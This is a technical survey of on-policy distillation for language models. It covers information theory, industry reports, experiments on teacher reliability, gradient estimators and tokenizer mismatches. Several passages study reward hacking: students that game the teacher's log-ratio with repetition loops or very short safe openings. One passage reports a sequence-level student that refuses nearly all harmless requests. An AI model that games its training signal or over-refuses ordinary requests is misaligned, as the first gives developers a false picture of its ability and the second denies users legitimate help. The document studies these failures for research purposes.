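Thinking Machines explain these savings with information theory. In their account, reinforcement learning teaches O(1) bits per episode (one rollout), an amount that does not grow with the rollout's length, while distillation teaches O(N) bits, an amount that grows in proportion to the number of tokens, N.

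The O(1) part is easy to verify for a pass-or-fail reward. If the model succeeds with probability p, learning the result provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit at most, when p is one half. For Karpathy's example of a model that succeeds 3 times in 100, it is 0.19 bits, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 100,000.

An earlier Thinking Machines post, *LoRA Without Regret*, argues that outcome rewards carry little information and gives some experimental support. In one reinforcement learning run, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, which could provide at most 320,000 bits. A LoRA with 3 million parameters should have ample room for that, and training it worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's parameters. The post's claim that dense supervision provides bits in proportion to the number of tokens is more tentative,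 qualified with "arguably".

Scoring N tokens may not provide N useful bits. Where the student and teacher already agree, the score is close to zero and the student has little to learn. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles*, a post on an open-source training framework, gives figures that allow a rough estimate. The teacher had learned through reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems in about 6,200 tokens, while the student, the same model before that training, used about 18,700. At the start of distillation, the reverse KL was about 0.045 per token, or 0.065 bits. This is the average evidence each token provides that the student wrote it rather than the teacher. Over 18,700 tokens, the total is about 1,200 bits, which is far more than an outcome reward provides but only about 6% of what one bit per token would give.

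Many of those bits were probably redundant. The student's rollouts shrank to roughly the teacher's length after the first update, which suggests that a large share of the scores simply favored shorter reasoning. Bits also differ in value, because a teacher's preference for "therefore" over "so" adds to the reverse KL just as a preference for the right method does, but doesn't improve accuracy.

The measured savings are also well below what the token count would suggest. Reasoning answers often run to thousands of tokens, yet the student in the matched experiment needed only 7 to 10 times fewer steps. The number of steps doesn't directly measure information, because it also depends on how far each update can safely move the model, but the gap is still a reason not to read O(N) as a forecast of the speed-up. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) asks why reinforcement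 learning succeeds at all if its rewards carry so little information. Part of the reason may be that those few bits concern whether the answer is correct, which is what developers care about.

### What "unhackable" means

Thinking Machines' claim that reverse KL is "unhackable" is mathematically true in a narrow sense. Averaged over the student's own outputs, the log-ratio reward is at most zero, and it equals zero only when the student's distribution matches the teacher's. A process reward model has no such guarantee, which is why "Thank you." could earn a top score from one. If a student began every solution with "Thank" and the teacher assigned that opening a probability of one in a million, the log-ratio reward for that token would be about −13.8.

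But the teacher can be wrong, and a student that matches it perfectly has a reverse KL of zero while making the same mistakes. If the teacher learned to exploit a flawed reward during its own training, the student learns that too. Agarwal and colleagues noted in 2023 that distillation may be only a proxy for the real objective, and showed how to combine it with a task reward.

The guarantee also applies only when the student gets close to the teacher, which a small student may be unable to do. Gu and colleagues reported "reward hacking" with this method, mainly in small students, which sometimes produced repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly.

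The question in the ice-cube rollout looks like arithmetic, but the correct answer is zero because the ice melts. The teacher, which has 235 billion parameters to the student's 4 billion, solves the problem correctly on its own. Yet it did not penalize the student's wrong final answer, because the number followed predictably from the calculation before it.

With a discount factor of zero, the wrong ending also has no effect on the scores of earlier tokens. The student can learn from this rollout only because the teacher gave low probabilities to the phrases that led to the wrong answer. If the teacher had given those phrases high probabilities, the whole answer could have received almost no penalty.

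### From small models to merged specialists

Alibaba used on-policy distillation (OPD) to train small models from large ones. In 2026, several developers began using it to combine specialist models, each trained for an area such as mathematics, programming or web search, usually with reinforcement learning. A single student generates rollouts in all these areas, and the specialist for each area scores them.

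The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, compares the student with its best teacher on each test. Three of the tests below involve agents: SWE-Bench Verified (real software bugs), τ²-Bench (customer-service tasks with tools), and BrowseComp (difficult web searches).

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
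| HMMT (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| τ²-Bench | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student scored slightly higher than its teachers in mathematics and customer service. It closed most of the gap in software engineering but less than a third of the gap in web search, which contradicts the report's statement that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance "across all domains". Possible reasons for the web search result include the length of the searches and the search teacher's training, which was supervised fine-tuning, while the other four teachers in the table came from reinforcement learning. The results also don't isolate the teachers' contribution, because Xiaomi adds an outcome-based advantage to the log-ratio by default.

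Z.ai, another Chinese developer, trains its models in several stages of reinforcement learning, and each stage can erode skills learned in earlier ones. To recover those skills, the last stage of training uses OPD with checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers, according to *GLM-5* (2026). Thinking Machines had already tried this on a small scale. Training Qwen3-8B partly on internal company documents lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. OPD with the original model as the teacher raised the score to 83% without reducing the student's knowledge of the documents.

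DeepSeek went furthest, using on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist models to entirely replace the stage that used to train one model on a mixture of reinforcement learning tasks (*DeepSeek-V4*). It scores the full vocabulary at each position, rather than only the sampled token, because it considers the sampled-token version noisy and often unstable.

Developers disagree on whether the student still needs outcome rewards. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) argues that they are largely redundant, because reinforcement learning has already built them into the specialists' probabilities. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a similar approach, which uses six specialists and no task rewards in the final stage. The argument holds where a specialist's probabilities still predict success, but they may be less reliable on the student's rollouts, because the specialist learned them on its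 own. Xiaomi's outcome term checks the result without relying on the teacher.

Teachers used together can also produce log-ratios on different scales. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) found that log-ratios from an instruction-following teacher were 2.3 to 4.4 times as spread out as those of all the teachers together, while those from a mathematics teacher were about half as spread out. Without rescaling, the student may learn mostly from the teacher with the largest log-ratios, which is not necessarily the most useful one.

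For long tasks, these pipelines still depend heavily on outcome rewards. Z.ai trained GLM-5's coding and search agents with reinforcement learning on complete attempts, in more than 10,000 environments that check the result automatically. Xiaomi trained its coding specialist in about 120,000 such environments. OPD then passes on skills that the specialists learned this way. *Micius-Flash* (2026) uses OPD for the same purpose, with four teachers that score whole sequences of agent actions.

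*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Bowen Zhang, 2026) treats such company reports as evidence of what developers use and separates them from research on how well the methods work. The survey also describes a change that Z.ai made for GLM-5.2, a later model. The company stopped scoring attempts only against one another because of long agent sessions, in which summaries replace some of the earlier text. It wanted a separate advantage for each token and got these from a value network within reinforcement learning, not from a teacher.

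## How teacher reliability falls as answers grow longer: the Tsinghua experiments

The company reports above give end results but include little data on how useful a teacher's scores remain deep into a long answer. Li and colleagues, a team based mainly at Tsinghua University, measured this on mathematics problems. They found that long rollouts could make training unstable, and that a teacher could seldom correct an answer after many thousands of tokens of the student's reasoning. They also found that one teacher's scores separated right answers from wrong ones, yet the student learned nothing from that teacher.

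### One student and two teachers

The student in the main experiments was R1-Distill-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate solutions from R1. The first teacher, JustRL-1.5B, is the same model after further reinforcement learning on mathematics. The second, R1-Distill-7B, is a larger model that DeepSeek trained the same way as the student, and it scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B.

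Li and colleagues ran OPD with each teacher on about 17,000 competition problems. They scored the student's 16 highest-ranked tokens at each position, though scoring only the sampled token worked about as well in a separate comparison. With JustRL-1.5B as its teacher, the student closed more than 80% of the accuracy gap between them on three competitions, but it did not improve with R1-Distill-7B. A 7-billion-parameter student also improved with a teacher that had gone through extra reinforcement learning, but changed little with a 14-billion-parameter teacher trained with the student's own recipe.

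### Longer rollouts and late collapse

To test the effect of length, the team distilled JustRL-1.5B into the student six times, for 200 steps each, with rollout limits of 500, 1,000, 3,000, 7,000, 10,000 and 15,000 tokens. The runs at 3,000 and 7,000 tokens gave the best results. The two shortest limits supplied too few scored tokens for efficient learning. At 10,000 and 15,000 tokens, accuracy levelled off or fell, and training collapsed late in the run. The student and teacher suddenly shared far fewer of their top-ranked tokens, and the gradients grew much larger.

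The student's entropy also jumped. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is 0.69 if two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, and 0.06 if one has 0.99 and the other 0.01. In the 15,000-token setting, high entropy appeared first at the end of the answers and then spread towards the beginning between steps 180 and 250. The teacher's entropy on the same text followed a similar pattern.

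Li and colleagues suggest that prefix drift makes the teacher's late scores noisier, which then destabilizes the student. This is plausible, and noisy late scores can also damage the beginning of an answer because the same parameters produce every token. But the measurements don't show whether the noise or the instability came first, because a teacher also becomes uncertain when the student's text is already incoherent, whatever the cause. A higher length limit also adds more tokens to each update, so the six runs differ in more than the length of the prefix.

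*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives some support for short limits. It uses a related method with R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, favors a limit of 2,000 tokens over one of 6,000, and gives unreliable late prefixes as a plausible reason.

Two other teams, however, trained the same student with JustRL-1.5B as the teacher and a limit of 16,384 tokens, and neither run collapsed. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 8.1 points on six competitions, compared with 0.2 points when R1-Distill-7B was the teacher. Long rollouts alone are therefore not enough to cause a collapse. Both teams scored only the sampled token, and Cui and colleagues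 also used different problems and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Any of these differences might have helped prevent a collapse. Both runs also stopped after 200 updates, about when Li's 15,000-token run was breaking down.

### A collapse at a shorter limit

Cui and colleagues did reproduce a collapse with another student-teacher pair from Li's paper, at a limit of only 8,192 tokens. The student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has had no post-training, and the teacher was Qwen3-4B. The table compares this pair with the successful one on AIME problems.

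| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens | Answers that hit the limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B before OPD | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B after OPD | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base before OPD | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base after OPD | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

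After training, the Qwen student wrote text that its teacher almost never writes. To find out why, Cui and colleagues took answers each student had written before training and sorted them into ten groups by average teacher score. The teacher JustRL-1.5B gave higher scores to answers that were correct and shorter. The teacher Qwen3-4B gave its highest scores to long, repetitive answers that hit the length limit, and almost none of these were correct. Such answers were rare at first, but training made them common. Cui and colleagues call this reward hacking, the term Gu and colleagues had used for their small students' repeated phrases.

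Two changes to training improved accuracy with the same teacher. Leaving out rollouts that hit the limit raised average accuracy on four competitions from 10.2% to 13.2%, although only about 10% of the rollouts then contributed to training. Starting from a student that had first imitated the teacher's solutions gave 16.4% and avoided the collapse. Li and colleagues had recommended this warm-up after it improved their results with the same student and teacher models. Part of the benefit may come from the extra training, which covered up to 200,000 of the teacher's answers.

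Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, traced a similar collapse to a mismatch between the special tokens that the student and teacher use to end an answer. Their student was also Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with Qwen3-8B as its teacher. Each time the student finished an answer, its end token received a very large penalty. The student almost never sampled the teacher's end token, so training could not reinforce it. As a result, the student stopped using its own end token before it learned to use the teacher's. By the end of training, 95% of rollouts reached the length limit. Treating the two end tokens as equivalent reduced this to 25%, as did ignoring the gradient at the student's end token.

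This may also account for some of what Cui and colleagues found, since Qwen3-4B belongs to the same family of post-trained models. If an end token scores −22, it lowers the average per-token score of a 1,000-token answer by 0.022, while an answer that never ends avoids the penalty. They did not test this explanation.

The experiment also weakens the case for one of Li's indicators of success, the overlap between the tokens that the two models rank highest. The teacher's probability on the shared tokens was 0.988 in the collapsed run and 0.989 in the repaired run. The models agreed in the collapsed run because the teacher also tended to repeat itself after a repetitive prefix. When Zhang and colleagues had the teacher continue the student's text, it looped more often if the student had begun to repeat itself or was about to. The teacher rarely looped when it started from the problem alone.

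The training schedule can also affect whether answers end. *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) compares two ways of dividing 128 rollouts into updates. After 16 updates of 8 rollouts, 42 or 43 of 64 test answers reached a 4,096-token limit, compared with 3 before training. After 4 updates of 32 rollouts, answers grew longer but still ended. However, models trained on the second schedule also often failed to stop when they ran at full numerical precision.

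### Handing an unfinished answer to the teacher

Li and colleagues tested the effect of the prefix more directly. They had the student answer 2,000 problems and kept only the rollouts that exceeded 16,000 tokens. They then cut each rollout at several points and had the teacher finish it from there. The teacher's continuation improved accuracy by 37 percentage points after a 1,000-token prefix. The improvement shrank at every later cut, falling to 2 points after 16,000 tokens.

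The choice of rollouts probably makes the decline look steeper than it would be for ordinary answers. A student that is still writing after 16,000 tokens has often gone wrong, so the teacher can help much more by taking over early than late. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates rollouts by whether the student's final answer was right. When the student had been wrong, the teacher completed rollouts successfully markedly less often the later it took over. The pattern was clearly different when the student had been right.

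This selection does not fully explain the decline. *O$^2$PD* (2026) ran a similar test on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, in which the teacher took over after a given fraction of each student answer. The teacher, Qwen3-4B, solved 85.8% of the problems alone, and the student, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 73.8%. The later the teacher took over, the less accurate it was. Some of this fall is unavoidable, because a teacher that takes over just before the last token can do no better than the student, even if it judges reasoning perfectly. This objection applies less to Li's result, because the student had not finished its answer at 16,000 tokens.

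A teacher that can no longer rescue an answer may still give useful scores. OPD compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's, so the teacher only has to be better than the student at that point. Suppose that the student has made a mistake and can either continue or write "Wait" and go back. In an invented example, the two models assign these probabilities:

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Log-ratio reward |
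|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with the mistake | 0.95 | 0.70 | −0.31 |
| "Wait" | 0.05 | 0.30 | +1.79 |

The teacher would continue with the mistake 70% of the time, so it would do badly in a takeover test, but its scores would still push the student in the right direction. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes this kind of split in the teacher's probability between staying consistent with a flawed prefix and returning to the right answer. A teacher that can solve a problem may also give poor scores, as in Thinking Machines' ice-cube example.

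Measurements suggest that the token scores often become uninformative late in a rollout. In *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* (2026), their standard deviation dropped from 2.08 to 0.61, and the teacher's preference for its first choice over its second was weaker late in the answer. *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (2026) reports that as the text grew longer, teachers of agents gave more probability to the student's own tokens and became worse at telling correct continuations from incorrect ones. But small late scores can also mean that the student needs little correction there, so their size alone doesn't prove that the teacher has become unreliable.

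Better evidence for prefix drift comes from varying which model writes the prefix. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) kept the student and the teacher, Qwen3-8B, fixed and used prefixes from several models. The student learned most when the teacher's own model had written the prefixes, and less when a larger or stronger model had. If errors in the prefix were the only problem, a stronger model's prefixes should have worked at least as well, so how familiar the prefix is to the teacher appears to matter separately from those errors.

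Failed answers still seem to be poor training material. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restricted OPD to problems the student could not currently solve. Accuracy fell in all eight combinations of model and method they tried, even as the student's distribution kept moving closer to the teacher's. The same procedure raised accuracy by 4.6 points when training did not concentrate on failures.

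Li and colleagues infer from their length and takeover tests that OPD may not extend well to longer reasoning or to agents that act over many turns. They are extrapolating from experiments that used only mathematics problems and student models with at most 7 billion parameters.

### Informative scores that do not teach

Length cannot explain why R1-Distill-7B failed where JustRL-1.5B succeeded, since the student and the rollout limit were the same. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether the failing teacher's scores contained any information about correctness. They averaged the log-ratio reward over each rollout's tokens and compared the averages for correct and incorrect rollouts using the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two correct rollouts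 average −0.04 and −0.08, and two incorrect ones average −0.06 and −0.12. The correct rollout scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

JustRL-1.5B had an AUROC of 0.73, and R1-Distill-7B had 0.75. By this measure, the teacher that failed was as reliable as the one that worked. But the measure does not test whether the penalties fall on the tokens that caused the mistakes. It may also reflect problem difficulty, if the student is more often right and closer to its teacher on easier problems.

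*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a similar measure, how well a teacher's scores separated right from wrong rollouts, did predict how well training went. The student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the most accurate teacher was the least effective. Together with the earlier result, this suggests that a teacher's scores need to track correctness, but that this is not enough for training to succeed.

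Li hypothesizes that the remaining difference arises because the failing teacher's token scores pull the student's parameters in conflicting directions. Each scored token contributes a gradient, and the update adds these up. If one token pushes a parameter by +3.0 and another by −2.8, the net push is only 0.2, whereas two tokens that each push by +0.5 produce a net push of 1.0. Late in training, R1-Distill-7B's scores on shared tokens were larger than JustRL-1.5B's, yet its gradients were smaller throughout, which is what cancellation would produce. The team did not measure gradient directions and presents the idea as untested.

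The nearest test so far comes from Zhang and colleagues. They compared each token's score with what happened to that token's probability after an update. When an update used just one position, a positive score almost always raised the token's probability and a negative score lowered it. As they included more positions, the agreement fell, and in ordinary training it was about 50%, no better than a coin toss. For a small update, the change in the log-probability of yᵢ, the token at position i, is approximately

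Δ log π(yᵢ) ≈ η Aᵢ‖hᵢ‖² + η Σⱼ≠ᵢ Aⱼ⟨hᵢ, hⱼ⟩

where η is the learning rate, Aᵢ is the token's score and hᵢ is the gradient of its log-probability. The first term moves the token in the direction of its own score. The second adds the side effects of every other token j, which depend on how closely the two gradients align, and it can outweigh the first. In one batch with a mismatched pair, a single end token produced almost a third of the total side effects among 200 selected positions.

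So tokens interfere strongly with one another, but this doesn't confirm Li's hypothesis. Agreement was near 50% across different teacher–student pairs, so this interference doesn't distinguish good teachers from bad ones. A token can also move against its own score because many other gradients reinforce one another, which would make the total update larger instead of smaller.

The small gradients have simpler explanations. The training loss with R1-Distill-7B was much lower from the start, which suggests that this teacher disagreed less with the student overall and so had less to correct. The larger scores late in training are also less surprising given that the student had by then moved close to JustRL-1.5B and most of their disagreement had gone. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) identifies another cause. A token contributes almost no gradient when the student is already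 nearly certain of it. When training used only such tokens, replacing the teacher's scores with random ones left performance essentially unchanged.

### Compatible thinking and new knowledge

Li and colleagues propose two conditions for successful OPD. The first is that the student and teacher have compatible thinking patterns, which the team measures mainly by the overlap between the two models' top-ranked tokens. As evidence, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two teachers of broadly similar ability: Alibaba's post-trained Qwen3-4B and a 4B base model that the team had trained with reinforcement learning. The second teacher had more overlap with the student at the start and produced a better student, even though the two teachers' overlap with the student later became similar.

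That comparison has two weaknesses. The second teacher had been trained on the same 17,000 problems that the team then used for distillation, and the team found in another experiment that OPD works better on problems from the teacher's own training. The first teacher may have had the mismatched end token that Zhang and colleagues identified. A high initial overlap also doesn't guarantee success. Li and colleagues note in their introduction that a weaker teacher can succeed even when its initial alignment is lower than that of a stronger teacher that fails.

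The second condition is that the teacher has abilities the student did not acquire from its own training. In both the DeepSeek and Qwen families, teachers with extra reinforcement learning produced much larger gains than teachers trained with the same recipe as the student.

The teacher doesn't need to know the answers, so "knowledge" is a slightly misleading word here. When Yang and colleagues repeated the two-teacher comparison at 16,384 tokens, they also built a set of 7,000 problems that both teachers had failed in a single attempt. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, training on these problems raised the student's average accuracy by 6.1 points, compared with 4.4 points for problems that both teachers had solved. With R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, training on either set produced no gain.

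Yang and colleagues argue that the student learns, among other things, where to keep several lines of reasoning open. To test this, they built an artificial teacher by rescaling the student's own token probabilities at each position to match JustRL-1.5B's entropy, without changing the ranking of the tokens. After 100 steps, this teacher had improved the student by 2.2 points, compared with 4.8 for JustRL-1.5B. An unmodified copy of the student would have given every token a score of zero, so the gain must have come from the change in entropy.

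The student may also gain few entirely new abilities. Cui and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each of 90 AIME problems before and after training with JustRL-1.5B. The trained student was far more accurate on a single attempt, but the original student caught up as the number of attempts grew. After further sampling and a manual check, they found no problem that only the trained student could solve. The procedure was biased towards this result, because only the original student received extra attempts, up to 1,024 on disputed problems. Still, the results suggest that JustRL-1.5B mostly made the student more likely to find solutions it could already find with enough attempts.

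In one test, Li's team used JustRL-1.5B as the student and R1-Distill-1.5B, the weaker model it was trained from, as the teacher. Distillation removed almost exactly the improvement that reinforcement learning had added. The team then repeated the experiment with R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, which scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. The student still got worse in nearly the same way and ended at about the same level.

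The team concludes that the two teachers give nearly identical targets on the student's text, despite differing in size. If so, R1-Distill-1.5B had little to learn from R1-Distill-7B because it already favoured the same tokens. The matching accuracy curves support this but don't prove it, since different targets could lead to the same accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also found that R1-Distill-1.5B gave less probability to the 7B model's preferred tokens than to JustRL-1.5B's, which is hard to reconcile with near-identical targets. It is clearer that distilling from a teacher with a higher test score can erase what a student learned through reinforcement learning.

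## Judging one sampled token at a time: bias, variance and repetition loops

Most OPD software takes two shortcuts. It scores each token by the disagreement at that position alone, and it uses the teacher's probability for only the token the student sampled. In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) defend the first shortcut but criticize the second. Their criticism conflicts with the Tsinghua experiments, in which scoring only the sampled token worked about as well as scoring sixteen tokens.

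### Deleting the future

The full objective of OPD is to match the teacher's distribution over whole answers. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio for an answer of T tokens is the sum of the token log-ratios, r₁ + … + r_T. Training tries to raise the average of this sum. If gₜ is the direction in parameter space that makes token t more likely, the sequence-level gradient is

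E[(r₁ + … + r_T) × (g₁ + … + g_T)]

where E is the average over answers the student writes. The rewards also depend directly on the student's probabilities, but that contribution averages to zero.

Multiplying out the brackets gives T² products, each pairing the reward at one position with the gradient at the same or another position. Products that pair an earlier reward with a later token's gradient average to zero. The earlier rewards are already fixed when the student samples token t, and gₜ averages to zero because the other tokens lose whatever probability one token gains. Suppose the student writes "first" with probability 0.6 and "the" with probability 0.4. Sampling "first" contributes +0.4 to the gradient for the logit of "first" (the raw score that the model converts into a probability), and sampling "the" contributes −0.6. The average is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

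Without the past terms, the sequence-level gradient is the average of

Σₜ (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T) gₜ

so each token's score is its own log-ratio plus all the later ones. The token-level version deletes the later ones and keeps Σₜ rₜgₜ. A four-token answer has 16 products, of which 6 average to zero, and the token-level version deletes another 6. The table shows the effect on the answer "Add first: 20" from the arithmetic example.

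| Token | Token-level score | Sequence-level score |
|---|---|---|
| Add | −0.69 | −2.65 |
| first | −2.30 | −1.96 |
| : | +0.22 | +0.34 |
| 20 | +0.12 | +0.12 |

At the sequence level, "Add" gets the largest penalty because of the tokens that came after it. That penalty is unfair if "Add" usually leads to a good answer, but only other answers that begin with "Add" can correct it.

The six deleted products do not generally average to zero, so the token-level gradient is biased. Bowen Zhang's survey stresses that this bias is relative to the whole-answer objective. For a fixed prefix, the sampled token gives an unbiased estimate of the reverse-KL gradient at that position.

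### What the deletion buys

The token-level estimate is biased, but its variance has a much lower upper bound than that of the sequence-level estimate. Suppose an answer has T tokens, each log-ratio has size at most B, and each token gradient has size at most C. The token-level estimate adds up T products of a log-ratio and a gradient, so its size is at most TBC. The sequence-level estimate multiplies a sum of T log-ratios by a sum of T gradients, so its size can reach T²BC. Variance cannot exceed the average squared size, which gives bounds of O(T²) and O(T⁴). Doubling the length of an answer multiplies the first bound by 4 and the second by 16.

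These are worst cases. If the rewards and gradients were independent and averaged zero, the token-level variance would grow roughly as T and the sequence-level variance as T², so the token-level estimate would still be less noisy, but by a factor of about T instead of T². The bound also applies to an estimate without a baseline, and part of the sequence-level noise is predictable because log-ratios are negative on average, so early tokens get a large negative total whatever the student writes.

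A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives intermediate versions, in which a reward k tokens ahead counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 tokens ahead keeps 37% of its weight. Unlike a baseline, a discount changes the average gradient as well as its noise. Fu and colleagues tried five values of γ in a toy task where a policy with about 4,000 parameters learned from two teachers to move a point along a line. The point moved towards its targets with γ = 0, but often drifted off and settled in the wrong place with γ = 1. In several runs, the gradient variance at γ = 0.75 or 1 stayed at least ten times higher than at small values of γ.

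The case for token-level scores is stronger if the teacher's late scores are also the worst ones. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, model each log-ratio as an ideal value plus independent noise whose standard deviation grows with position, δ at the first token, 2δ at the second and so on. The first token's sequence-level score collects the noise from every position, and its expected squared error is

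δ²(1² + 2² + … + T²) = δ²T(T + 1)(2T + 1)/6

which grows as O(T³). For T = 4 and δ = 0.1:

| Position | Error of token-level score | Error of sequence-level score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

With eight tokens, the first token's sequence-level error would be 2.04. A discount of 0.5 would cut the error in the four-token case from 0.30 to about 0.03.

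However, the 0.01 measures only noise, not bias. If the ideal later rewards add up to D, the token-level score misses the sequence-level target by D, and its total squared error is 0.01 + D². It is the better estimate only if D is smaller than about 0.54 in either direction. Assuming independence, on the other hand, can favor the sequence-level score by understating its error. If all four errors always had the same sign and moved together, its squared error would be (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4)² = 1.

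Zhang and colleagues also compared the two methods in a simulated navigation task. Both worked when the student's initial target lay 30° or 45° away from the teacher's, but only the token-level method worked at 60° or more. Sequence-level training did better with an optimal teacher, which fits the idea that unreliable later scores cause the damage.

The sequence-level gradient may have a problem besides noise. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, prove that even the exact gradient favours tokens after which the student and teacher already agree. At each position, it behaves like token-level training with an altered teacher, whose probability for each token is multiplied by e⁻ᴷ, where K is the reverse KL over the tokens that follow.

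In an invented example, a teacher refuses a request with probability 0.175 and otherwise helps. Refusals are short and alike, so K is 0.1 after a refusal, while K is 5 after the start of a helpful answer. The altered teacher therefore refuses 97% of the time. It becomes identical to the original teacher once the student matches the original everywhere, but a student that always refuses gets little practice at helpful answers. Strauss and colleagues observed something similar in a real model. Their teacher refused 17.5% of a set of harmless requests, and the student that learned from it at the sequence level refused nearly all of them. Students trained with token-level scores did not have this problem.

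The deleted terms still have value despite the noise and the pull towards agreement, because without them training doesn't penalize an early mistake for its later effects.

### Mostly negative scores

To study the second shortcut, Fu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student and OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher. The teacher is the student model after further training on written-out reasoning. At the first training step, most sampled tokens had negative scores. They argue that a few positive tokens then dominate training, and that these include fillers and short phrases that contribute little to the answer.

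The average score at a position is minus the reverse KL, so it is never above zero, and negative scores alone do not indicate a problem. *KL for a KL* (Oh, Song and colleagues, 2026) subtracts this average as a baseline to reduce noise. Across seven student–teacher pairs, this raised average accuracy by up to 3.6 points over ordinary sampled-token OPD. It also matched full-vocabulary training in up to 57.7% less time.

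The sizes of the scores probably matter more than their signs. A token's score has no lower limit, because the teacher's probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Mismatch Matters* that the most negative 1% of tokens supplied nearly half of the total gradient in one of their runs. This points to a few extreme penalties as the cause, whereas Fu and colleagues suggest a few rewarded fillers.

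### When the teacher joins the loop

In Fu's training runs, students sometimes kept reasoning after they had reached an answer, wrote "wait" over and over, or began producing malformed text. The teacher often gave these tokens high probabilities. A language model learns to continue patterns in its prefix, so after a sentence has appeared ten times, the model is likely to give an eleventh copy high probability.

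Yu and colleagues measured the effect with Qwen3 models. On a fixed set of problems, the share of the student's rollouts that contained loops rose from 16.8% before OPD to 48.4% after. One answer after OPD repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. The team also built prefixes with different numbers of repeats, and found that sixteen repeats reduced the KL between student and teacher by a factor of 63. Given prefixes from the student's own loops, the teacher continued the loop in 93% of cases.

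Repetition loops are a good test of the claim that a teacher's log-ratio is "unhackable". Suppose a student writes a 5,000-token answer with an average score of −0.05 per token, for a total of −250. Another answer of the same length runs normally for 100 tokens, then enters a loop at a token to which the student assigns a probability near 1 and the teacher one in a million. It repeats itself to the end with an average score of −0.0004 per token. Its total is about −5 − 13.8 − 2, or −21. The looping answer scores far better than the normal one, even though the teacher would almost never have started the loop.

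The mathematical guarantee still holds in this example, since no loop can score above the zero that a perfect match would get. But a student too small to match the teacher's reasoning can easily get close to zero by looping, so in practice a student can game the log-ratio. *Mismatch Matters* calls this "student-induced teacher hacking".

Gu and colleagues found that summed scores can reward short answers too. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* describes students that ended up writing little more than a safe opening such as "We are given the problem", which the teacher scored highly. In other runs, answers grew longer and the total score rose while performance fell.

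The totals do not explain how loops spread in token-level training, which scores each token separately and leaves a token's probability almost unchanged when its score is near zero. The teacher may assign the next repeat a higher probability than the student does. If the student gives it 0.90 and the teacher 0.99, the score is +0.10 and training strengthens the loop. In some of Fu's examples, the teacher appeared to reinforce repetition in this way. Training may also discourage the token that would have ended the answer.

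### The same text in different tokens

OPD compares probabilities for exact tokens, so the student and teacher can differ on the tokens even when they would produce the same text. Fu and colleagues give the example of the tag that opens a block of reasoning. The student writes it as three tokens, `<`, `think` and `>`, while the teacher would start with `<th` and then `ink`. The teacher therefore gives `<` a low probability, and the student is penalized for writing the same tag the teacher would have written.

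End tokens cause the same trouble. Zhang, Liao and colleagues found this in Qwen3 models, and Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, found it in Llama and Gemma models as well. The two Gemma models tend to use different end tokens even though their official lists are the same. With Qwen3, the student's probability for its own end token at the end of an answer fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero during training, while its probability for the teacher's usual end token was only about 10⁻¹¹.

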